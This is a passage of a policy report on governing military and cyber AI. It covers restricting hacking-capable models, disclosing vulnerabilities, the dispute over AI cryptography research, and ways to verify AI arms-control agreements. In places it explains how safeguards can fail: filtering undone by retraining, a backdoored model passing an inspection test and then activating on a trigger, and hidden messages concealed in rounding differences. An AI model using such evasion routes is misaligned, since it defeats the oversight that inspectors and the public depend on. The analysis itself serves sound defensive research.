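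Users can also put the missing material back by training the model on published exploits. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that filtering can withstand substantial retraining. They kept text about dangerous biology out of a small model's training data from the start, and the model was still poor at the subject after 10,000 steps of training on it. Moonshot's filter is probably easier to undo, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training and hacking depends less on specialised facts.

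*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, especially old systems that get little attention. The filtering that curbs the model's hacking ability also makes it somewhat worse at these checks, because defenders often have to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious.

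### How much time does restriction buy?

Moonshot aims not to release a model that extends "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI measured a gap of four to five months on cyber tasks, down from as much as ten in early 2025.

Restricting a model for longer than this gap gives little protection against attackers who can use the open-weight equivalent. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra should appear around January or February 2027. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, similarly warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

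Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly a defender can act. Suppose that using the restricted model to find a flaw, then writing and installing a patch, takes a website's owner one month, a hospital four months, and an army with a missile launcher twelve. The table shows when each would finish relative to the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model.

| Defender | Gap of 3 months | Gap of 4.5 months | Gap of 10 months |
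|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 2 months early | 3.5 months early | 9 months early |
| Hospital | 1 month late | 2 weeks early | 6 months early |
| Missile launcher | 9 months late | 7.5 months late | 2 months late |

The website benefits from restriction in every case, while the hospital barely benefits at the current gap. The army needs faster patch testing more than a longer restriction. These figures favor the defenders because they assume that no attacker gets into the vetted group and that every defender has access from the first day.

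The gap also leaves attackers with weaker models. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking exercises AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so open-weight models that are 4.5 months behind can complete exercises about half as long as the leading models can. This difference stops mattering when a network is no harder to break into than the shorter exercises.

Restricting access to a closed model could lengthen the gap itself, because the model is harder to distill when only a small group can use it. But a company with a monopoly on a powerful model attracts spies. The gap has roughly halved since early 2025, so a plan that depends on it growing again seems optimistic.

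### Reporting flaws or keeping them secret

One of the 11 UN norms encourages the reporting of vulnerabilities. In the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishes the details only after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the maker time to prepare a patch while the details are withheld from attackers.

Governments have reasons to keep some security flaws secret. An intelligence agency may need one to read a terrorist's messages, and an army may want one to disable an enemy's air defences. The United States has a formal procedure in which several agencies weigh these uses against the danger to its own networks. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which could let its intelligence services use a flaw before a patch exists.

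WannaCry spread using an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had reportedly used it for years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft.

The case for keeping a software flaw secret is strongest when nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency with 20 secret flaws would expect others to find about one a year. If AI raised the rate to a hypothetical 50 percent, they would find ten. The agency's own country would be exposed to those ten, and the agency would have less time to use them before somebody patched them. Capable models searching the same popular programs should find many of the same flaws, which weakens the case for hoarding them.

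AI also strains the system for reporting software flaws. If a model finds 500 flaws in a week, two volunteers maintaining the software cannot repair them all before a 90-day publication deadline. Publishing the unrepaired flaws on schedule would help attackers, but waiting would leave users unaware of the risk. A developer that sends a tested patch with each report, as Google DeepMind does with CodeMender, saves the volunteers much of the work.

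### The dispute over AI research on cryptography

A flaw in an encryption method is much harder to repair than a flaw in one program. Thousands of products may use the method, and replacing it can take years. An intelligence service can also record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns to break the encryption, even if the flaw has been patched since they were recorded.

Anthropic could safely publish its attack on HAWK because nobody relied on the scheme yet. Other findings were more sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough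 compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA has since disputed that it is slowing down AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

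On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop attacks on encryption, but they did not announce a pause.

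Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had replied to the reports a day earlier. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between companies and security agencies, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

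The joint statement supports the point about containment, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could probably find them too and might not tell anyone. A pause by American companies would then delay only the people most likely to warn the public. The case for a pause is stronger if the discoveries need so much compute that few others could repeat them, or if thieves could steal a finished method they could not have built themselves. Outsiders cannot tell whether either condition holds while the findings remain secret.

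Governments can warn people without publishing the method of attack. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers, and issued guidelines for doing so. A bank can act on this advice without knowing the mathematics behind the attack. But if the method stays secret, the bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check whether the replacements share the weakness.

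### Voluntary rules for suppliers

Companies that sell to armed forces make many of the decisions about access. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is meant to give these companies common voluntary guidelines, covering choices from system design and data to testing and support after a sale. UNIDIR presented the project in January 2026 and is developing it with the UN's human rights office. Contributing does not commit a company to following the guidelines. Contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and some others have chosen to remain anonymous.

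Guidelines of this kind could delay the spread of offensive tools if suppliers agreed to check who their customers are and to cut off those who resell or misuse a product. But a buyer turned away by a careful supplier can go to a careless one, and the careful supplier loses the sale. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, call this a collective action problem and conclude that self-governance will not be enough without government intervention. The small and medium-sized companies they consulted commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they felt less equipped than the large developers to deal with them.

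The framework also covers only the military domain, but attackers can use a general-purpose model from a company that has never sold anything to an army. Such a company may not think the rules apply to it. The guidelines would give the suppliers they do cover some extra paperwork, which a large contractor can handle more easily than a small security firm.

Defence ministries could make the guidelines more effective by writing them into their contracts. In the hypothetical case of the brigade headquarters, the army buying the image model could refuse to pay the contractor unless it protects the model file, reports flaws and vets its other customers. These terms would bind the contractor even if the framework stayed voluntary, but they would not stop a ministry from ordering offensive tools for itself.

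## How could compliance be verified?

States that promise each other restraint want evidence that the other side is keeping its word, and how much evidence they can get depends on the promise. For example, two rivals might consider promising not to train any model above a compute limit, not to use AI in a specified military function, and not to attack a specified class of target, such as hospitals.

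### The evidence each promise would leave

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips running for months. Somebody has to buy, house, cool and power them, and hundreds of people are likely to know about the project. A state that broke a compute limit would therefore leave physical evidence, at least if the limit was high.

A ban on using AI for a named function gives inspectors much less to find. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A targeting officer's computer looks the same from outside whether the officer picked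 the target or clicked "approve" on a model's suggestion. The evidence consists of software, logs, written procedures and the officer's memory. The army controls nearly all of it and has good reasons to keep it secret.

If a state breaks a promise not to attack hospitals, the victim holds most of the evidence. The outage is obvious, and the damaged computers may contain malware and login records. Verification then mostly means identifying the attacker, which is uncertain, but an agreement could at least set rules for handling the evidence. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigates an alleged gas attack, it has several independent laboratories analyse the samples. Investigators of a cyberattack could likewise give copies of the hospital's disks to laboratories in several countries. That would guard against a biased laboratory, but not against a victim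 that had doctored the disks before they were copied.

Most research concerns the compute limit, because chips are the part of AI that an inspector can count. A state could report its own training runs, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed the first detailed scheme for checking such reports, and many later proposals build on it.

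*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as declared? Do the declared models have the required properties? Did the known data centres do any undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? A cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect a violation 95 percent of the time in a known data centre but only 20 percent of the time in a hidden one, the cheater will build a hidden one, and the whole system will have only a 20 percent chance of detecting the violation.

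### Satellites and electricity records

A state can photograph a rival's data centres from space without the rival's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups methods like this under "national technical means", the Cold War term for monitoring that requires little or no access. Data centres are usually recognisable by their cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

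A site of that size needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also list four proposed agreements, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations per training run. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If real training achieves 40 percent of that rate, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year.

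| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Would satellite pictures reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | about 80 | No |
| 10^25 operations | about 800 | Probably not |
| 10^27 operations | about 80,000 | Yes, unless the state hides it well |

Satellites could therefore help enforce only the loosest of these limits. A violator that wanted to reach 10^25 operations in three months instead of a year would need about 3,200 chips, still too few to stand out in satellite images.

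Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, because AI chips draw nearly constant power while most offices use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and inspectors would need the host country's utilities to provide the records. Even a correctly identified data centre might not be doing AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as highly feasible but says images probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from others.

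Sales records and company documents help trace the chips that pictures miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for a dozen secret training runs at the loosest limit in the table.

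A state that tried hard could perhaps hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding one underwater, though nobody yet knows whether such sites could be large enough to train leading models. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build underwater sites, so a cheating state might have to hire one and risk a leak. A site underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory would be less conspicuous. These estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

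### Chip registers and inspections

A register would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory until it is destroyed. This is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines that print the circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could record nearly every new chip.

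The millions of chips already in use are harder to register because their owners would have to declare them, and smugglers have moved many to places where nobody will do so. Chips could report their location by radio or over the internet, but an owner might tamper with the chip or fake the signal.

Inspectors would therefore have to examine some of the chips. In Shavit's scheme, they pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. They check that each number matches, to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. Then they read the chip's activity log and look for signs of tampering with the logging. An owner who did not want foreigners in the data centre could remove the sensitive storage and send the server to a neutral site.

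*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The strictest audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but they are not yet feasible.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose a state declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a banned training run. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would miss the violation about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300), as with the ambulance pictures in the weapons review. In general, if a share *f* of the chips is used in violation of the agreement and inspectors check *s* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of those used illegally is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*.

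For 95 percent confidence, they need roughly 3 divided by *f* checks:

| Chips declared | Share in a banned run that uses 10,000 | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | about 30 |
| 1 million | 1% | about 300 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share that violate the agreement and hardly at all on the total. Three hundred checks are enough to find a violation involving 1 percent of chips, whether there are 1 million or 10 million in total. But as the world makes more chips, a training run of a fixed size uses a smaller share of them, so inspectors need to make more checks to find it.

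The formula assumes that checking a chip used in a violation always reveals the violation. If inspectors detect only half of such violations, the effective share falls from 1 to 0.5 percent and they need about 600 checks. Inspectors who spread 300 checks evenly over a year make 25 a month, so they have only a 22 percent chance of catching a run that uses 1 percent of the chips for one month and leaves no log. They also need a way to handle false alarms, because if 1 check in 100 wrongly suggests tampering, 300 checks of a compliant state will produce about three accusations. Above all, inspectors can only pick registered chips, so sampling cannot reveal a hidden data centre.

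Shavit calculated how many inspectors it would take to have a 90 percent chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 operations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. With today's 20.2 million chips and the same assumed speed, it would take about 470 inspectors, and a limit ten times lower would require ten times as many. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a model that has barely passed it leaves almost no incriminating records.

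### Checking what a chip has been doing

Inspectors who have found a chip still need to know what it ran, and some chips can already provide evidence of this. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads at start-up and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current Nvidia chips, which also encrypt the data passing between them. A hospital can use attestation to confirm that a cloud company's software cannot read its patients' records.

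An arms control inspector cannot assume, as the hospital can, that both sides trust the manufacturer and that the machine's owner has no strong motive to take its chips apart. As *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains for a similar technology, attestation proves which code a machine loaded but not that the code is correct, and it does not protect against invasive physical attacks by the machine's owner. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to the properties of large AI models but also excludes physical attacks. China would also have to trust signatures from an American manufacturer, and the United States those from Huawei.

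Baker and colleagues consider current chips probably too insecure for this purpose. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own version of the technology and that of its competitor, AMD. Manufacturers cannot repair some hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a public formula computes from a file. Changing a single parameter of a model changes its fingerprint completely, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint. Two states could approve a version of the targeting software that contains no AI model and record its fingerprint. A chip that supports attestation could then regularly confirm that the officers' computers were still running that version. This is perhaps the best technical check available for a ban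 on AI in a named function, but it can't detect a forbidden model running on a separate laptop at the next desk.

Fingerprints are also awkward for software that changes often, such as the brigade's image model, because inspectors would have to approve a new fingerprint after every update.

Shavit proposes checking training by combining fingerprints with a partial repeat of the work. A chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip at random moments and fingerprints the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors later find a fingerprint on a chip, they ask for the matching transcript. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so a computer that both sides trust re-runs only a few randomly chosen stretches to check whether they lead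 from one recorded version to the next.

The repeated work may not match the original exactly, even if the developer is honest, because chips round their results. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of such sums often depends on how busy a server is. If inspectors accept small differences, a dishonest developer can hide unreported work or secret messages within them.

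Recent research has made a lot of progress on this problem. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, reproduce the rounding of Nvidia chips so that an auditor can repeat the work on an ordinary processor. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, imitated several types of Nvidia chip in software and got exact matches when re-running language models' answers. The auditor needs detailed information about the original run, which must avoid certain operations. Under those conditions, the rounding errors can help show which hardware and software produced an answer.

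Re-running declared work cannot reveal a job that the developer never declared. To detect one, inspectors could attach power meters or devices that record traffic between the chips, then check whether the declared jobs account for all the power or traffic measured. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for such a traffic recorder. Power meters are simpler but less precise. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 5 percent could hide the work of 5,000 chips. In a year, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times a limit of 10^25.

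### Testing a secret model on neutral premises

An army might let inspectors test its model if they could learn only the answer to one agreed question. Baker and colleagues describe a small computer centre that both sides help control. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, so that nobody can take the model out.

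Suppose an agreement bans AI targeting models that pick out people. The army delivers its image model in encrypted form, along with a digital fingerprint, and the inspectors bring their own test pictures. A computer runs the model on these pictures and displays only "pass" or "fail". This result is one bit of information, while a model with 13 billion parameters occupies about 200 billion bits. The inspectors do not learn which camouflage would hide a truck, so the test greatly eases the trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked many inspections.

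But the army could deliver a harmless model and use another one in battle. Inspectors would have to compare the delivered model's fingerprint with those of the models on computers in the field, which has the same weaknesses as attestation. A model with a backdoor could also pass the test on every picture, then start to recognise people when its owner adds a trigger. Inspectors could not tell from a single "fail" whether the army had cheated or the test had gone wrong. Finding out would take more questions, each of which would reveal a little more.

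AI agents might eventually do the follow-up work. Both sides would have to trust the agent first, but they could erase its memory afterwards, which they cannot do with a human inspector. AISI has tried part of the idea with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in a pilot that used secure chips to run confidential safety tests. However, Anthropic wanted the test to succeed, and no rival states have built a joint test centre.

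### Interviews and whistleblowers

Someone working on a secret project might report it, and a report becomes more likely as more people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent, by the same formula as for chips. With 20 carefully chosen people and the same individual chance, it would be 18 percent. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a secret project may need fewer people than it did when GPT-4 came out.

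Governments can make whistleblowing more likely. Beri and Baker (2026) studied cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, and recommend paying whistleblowers, protecting them, accepting anonymous reports and advising people before they decide whether to report. Many of these protections depend on the government wanting to hear the truth. An engineer who exposed a secret state programme could face prison for treason, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests secure anonymous channels and asylum for the engineer and their family.

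Inspectors could also interview staff at the sites they visit, a right that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors. Hundreds of people would find it hard to tell the same false story in detail, even if they rehearsed. For the ban on AI in a named function, interviews may be more useful than any device, because an officer knows whether the queue of targets comes from a model, even if the computer's records have disappeared. But the officer has probably sworn to keep military secrets, and the army will want to sit in on the interview.

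### Which methods exist?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by American, Chinese and other researchers, concluded that some verification methods are more mature than others. The table roughly summarizes the state of each method.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | In use | Small or disguised sites |
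| Electricity records | Exist, but the host must share them | Other industries have similar patterns |
| International chip register | Design | Chips sold before it starts |
| Chip inspections | Feasible now, but no treaty provides for them | Labour; chips missing from the register |
| Attestation | On sale in current chips | The owner can tamper with the chip |
| Model fingerprints | Routine for other software | Other computers nearby |
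| Re-running declared work | Works in research | Needs the developer's secret data |
| Traffic recorders and power sensors for treaty use | Design | Measurement error; possible spying |
| Neutral test centre | Design, with related pilots | The state may submit another model |
| Interviews | In use for chemical weapons | Rehearsed answers |
| Whistleblower programmes | In use within some countries | Small, loyal teams |

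Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers: security features in chips, traffic recorders, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7^6).

That figure holds only if the layers fail independently. A small secret site with unregistered chips would have no recorders or sensors attached, and inspectors would not know whom to interview. Such a site could defeat most of the layers at once, and the chance of discovery might fall back towards 30 percent. The combination should work much better against cheating inside a known data centre, where a technician who disables a sensor might talk about it later.

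### Small models, copied models and classified systems

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Many military models are far smaller. The largest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is a fiftieth of the strictest limit in the table of proposed agreements. A hundred H100s could train it in six days, and a model that only sorts photographs might need even less computation.

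Lower limits would catch more of these models but would be much more intrusive. One proposal reviewed by Koopmanschap and Barten would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a number that fits in two servers. Inspectors would then have to visit universities, hospitals and small companies. Baker and colleagues think that no verification system can hold back a particular capability forever, because training keeps getting more efficient. They think it can at most give others time to prepare defences.

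Running a finished model is even harder to police, because a break-in like GPT-6.2 Astra's needs so little compute. Shavit notes that inspectors could stop people from running copies of a banned model only by monitoring everyone's personal devices, and rejects this on ethical grounds. An agreement could require developers to encrypt their most capable models so that only monitored chips can run them, but this would not work for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

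Armed forces would object most to inspections of classified systems. A state may also have to prove a negative, such as the absence of AI in its nuclear command system, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats as a separate difficulty. Inspectors who searched that system thoroughly enough to be sure would learn how to disable it. According to the report, detailed rules about AI in weapons and other mobile devices would also face "severe political challenges".

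Even with full access, inspectors would struggle to judge whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. An officer who studies one target for ten minutes and an officer who approves a hundred in the same time both leave approvals in the log. The time between approvals might help inspectors tell them apart, if the two states agreed on a minimum and the army shared its logs. A precise promise, such as "two officers must independently confirm each launch order", would be easier to check than a general promise of human involvement. However, the army could still follow the agreed procedure during an inspection and a different one in war.

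### Monitoring equipment that can spy

A traffic recorder in a data centre has access to much of the information a spy would want. The host may fear that the recorder secretly transmits model files or contains a switch that can shut the chips down. The inspecting state worries that the host has broken into the recorder and is feeding it false data.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design and watch each other's devices being made. The host could dismantle some of the devices at random and limit what the rest can transmit. But random checks are much more likely to catch widespread tampering than a single altered device. If a spy agency has altered 10 of 100 devices and the host dismantles 30, the host has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one altered device. If the agency has altered only one, the chance is 30 percent, and one may be enough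 to steal a model.

The host could reduce the danger by keeping the recorders off the internet and having their data analysed on site, but the inspecting state would then find it harder to know that the results are genuine. Surprise checks and sealed cases that show damage would help, though inspectors could use each visit to spy, and the host could use it to accuse them of spying.

Some designs go further and make chips refuse to run without regular permission from a verifier. This could stop a violation instead of just exposing it, but an intruder who took over the permission system could switch off a country's AI chips during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which protects against one hostile government but not against a flaw in the locking mechanism. Armies are unlikely to accept such chips for work they depend on in war, so this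 enforcement would probably cover only civilian data centres.

### The comparison with nuclear and chemical inspections

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Nuclear inspectors measure how much uranium enters a plant, how much leaves and how much remains, then investigate any gap. Accounting for chip-hours follows the same logic. This method works best in known facilities, and satellites, inspections and informants have to cover unknown ones.

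Inspectors can also use physical measurements to answer a narrow question without learning a weapon's design, as they did with the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that INF inspectors also had a detector that distinguished banned SS-20 missiles from similar-looking SS-25s by the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can do this for an AI model. Researchers can examine a model's parameters, but they do not yet have a method that would convince all experts that it lacks a dangerous ability.

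*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear safeguards depend on measurable quantities and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms of plutonium roughly enough for a bomb, and the physics behind that figure does not change, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Copying a model also leaves nothing missing from an inventory, unlike moving plutonium to a secret site.

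*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a more hopeful study in which Mauricio Baker argued that the difficulties could become manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. This seems right for very large training runs, but it does not help much with hacking tools or targeting software, which need few chips.

Verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention resembles verifying limits on AI in one respect, because inspectors have to visit private factories that use dangerous ingredients to make harmless products. Inspectors can analyse a chemical sample and compare it with a list of banned substances, but a sample of code rarely shows whether a program is meant for defence or attack. The convention also allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no such inspection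 has ever taken place. A right to search hidden data centres might also go unused if governments feared the political consequences of a wrong accusation.

Nuclear inspections also leave out the countries that would matter most to an AI treaty. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, and the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. Other countries can decline the most intrusive inspections because the agreement on them is voluntary. An AI treaty with the same rules could inspect dozens of smaller countries but leave out the military laboratories of the United States and China.

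The nuclear system also took a long time to build. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. At that pace, an AI inspectorate founded in 2027 would agree on its inspection rules in 2040, when the first chips it registered would no longer be in use.

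## Which transparency and restraint measures have been proposed?

Rivals that refuse inspections can still tell each other some of what they are doing. In 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Helsinki to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance, so that nobody would mistake one for the start of an invasion. The Stockholm Document of 1986 also barred the largest exercises unless a state had announced them more than a year ahead.

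In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security describe similar confidence-building measures (CBMs) that states might adopt for military AI. They discuss the benefits and drawbacks of each measure, and most later proposals draw on their report.

### Publishing doctrine and spending

The simplest proposal is for states to publish how they intend to use military AI. In *Trust by Design?*, a brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan (2025) suggests an international registry, perhaps run by the UN. Governments would report each year on their doctrine, the types of AI system they are developing or using, their safety measures, and any accidents or near misses. The invented brigade's neighbours might learn that its army uses image models and that an officer approves every target, but not how to fool the models.

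The UN Register of Conventional Arms is an obvious template for reporting on military AI, but arms sales are easier to check. The buyer and seller of a tank can both report the sale, so a false report may not match the other party's. When an army trains its own image model, there is no trading partner whose report could contradict its own.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) proposes that members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) voluntarily tell each other about their spending on AI research, their AI-equipped weapons and any new doctrine for using them. This would add to what they already share under the Vienna Document, an OSCE agreement that covers defence plans, budgets and major purchases and lets any member ask another to explain its figures. The OSCE has 57 members, including the United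 States and Russia but not China.

Miotto concentrates on hardware because armies will not reveal the weaknesses of their software and experts do not agree on how to test it. A state that spots an AI-guided drone on its border may also care more about why the drone is there than about how well it navigates. Focusing on hardware makes sense for drones and armoured vehicles but offers little for cyber operations, which have no vehicle to show. The Vienna Document also leaves out warships and nuclear command systems, and because of Russia's war against Ukraine, Miotto does not expect its members to update it soon.

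OSCE members adopted 11 separate measures for computer networks in 2013 and five more in 2016, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. Governments voluntarily share their views on threats, their national strategies and their definitions of technical terms, and they report vulnerabilities along with the available remedies. Work on these measures continues despite the war. In May 2026, officials from eight countries, including Ukraine, met in Moldova to discuss protecting critical infrastructure and working with companies, according to the OSCE (2026). The Global Mechanism has inherited eight similar global measures that UN members agreed on in 2023 and 2024.

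A government could use both lists to describe its AI, although diplomats did not write either with AI in mind. Automatic cyber defence would be a useful subject. If two rivals each declared that their software never disables a foreign server without human approval, each would have less reason to fear a rapid exchange of attacks between machines. Neither could check the other's declaration, though it would look doubtful if a server went down within a second of an alarm.

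### Sharing how systems are tested

An army that fears falling behind may put an AI system into service before testing it properly. CNAS therefore proposes that governments publicly describe their testing procedures without giving the results for particular weapons. The United States already does this with its legal reviews of weapons. Governments could later agree on common standards, or have civilian scientists from rival countries work together on AI safety.

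If this measure leads a rival to test its weapons better, they will cause fewer accidents but also work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre leave governments to decide which danger is greater. That probably depends on the system. A false alarm from a rival's nuclear warning software could kill people on both sides, so both gain if the rival tests the software well. A more reliable targeting model would spare some civilians but also find more of the other side's military trucks.

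Wehsener and colleagues rank their proposed measures for nuclear command systems by how much effort each requires. An official might start by announcing that the country will write testing standards for its nuclear systems and follow them. Allies could then share their standards. The most ambitious measure is a multilateral agreement with inspections. Wehsener and colleagues similarly rank measures for cooperating against data poisoning and for educating policymakers about AI.

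Tests of the software alone leave out the people who use it. Marijan proposes a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force. The assessment is based on a questionnaire that Canada introduced in 2019 for automated government decisions. The army would record which tasks the software does, how heavy the operators' workload is, how the system can fail and who has the authority to stop it.

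Marijan cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had recommended. Israel has not published its procedures, so outsiders don't know how typical this was. At that speed, one officer can approve 180 targets an hour, compared with six if each takes ten minutes. Publishing review times would show rivals how carefully an army checks its targets, but also how quickly it could expand a bombing campaign, which is one reason an army might refuse.

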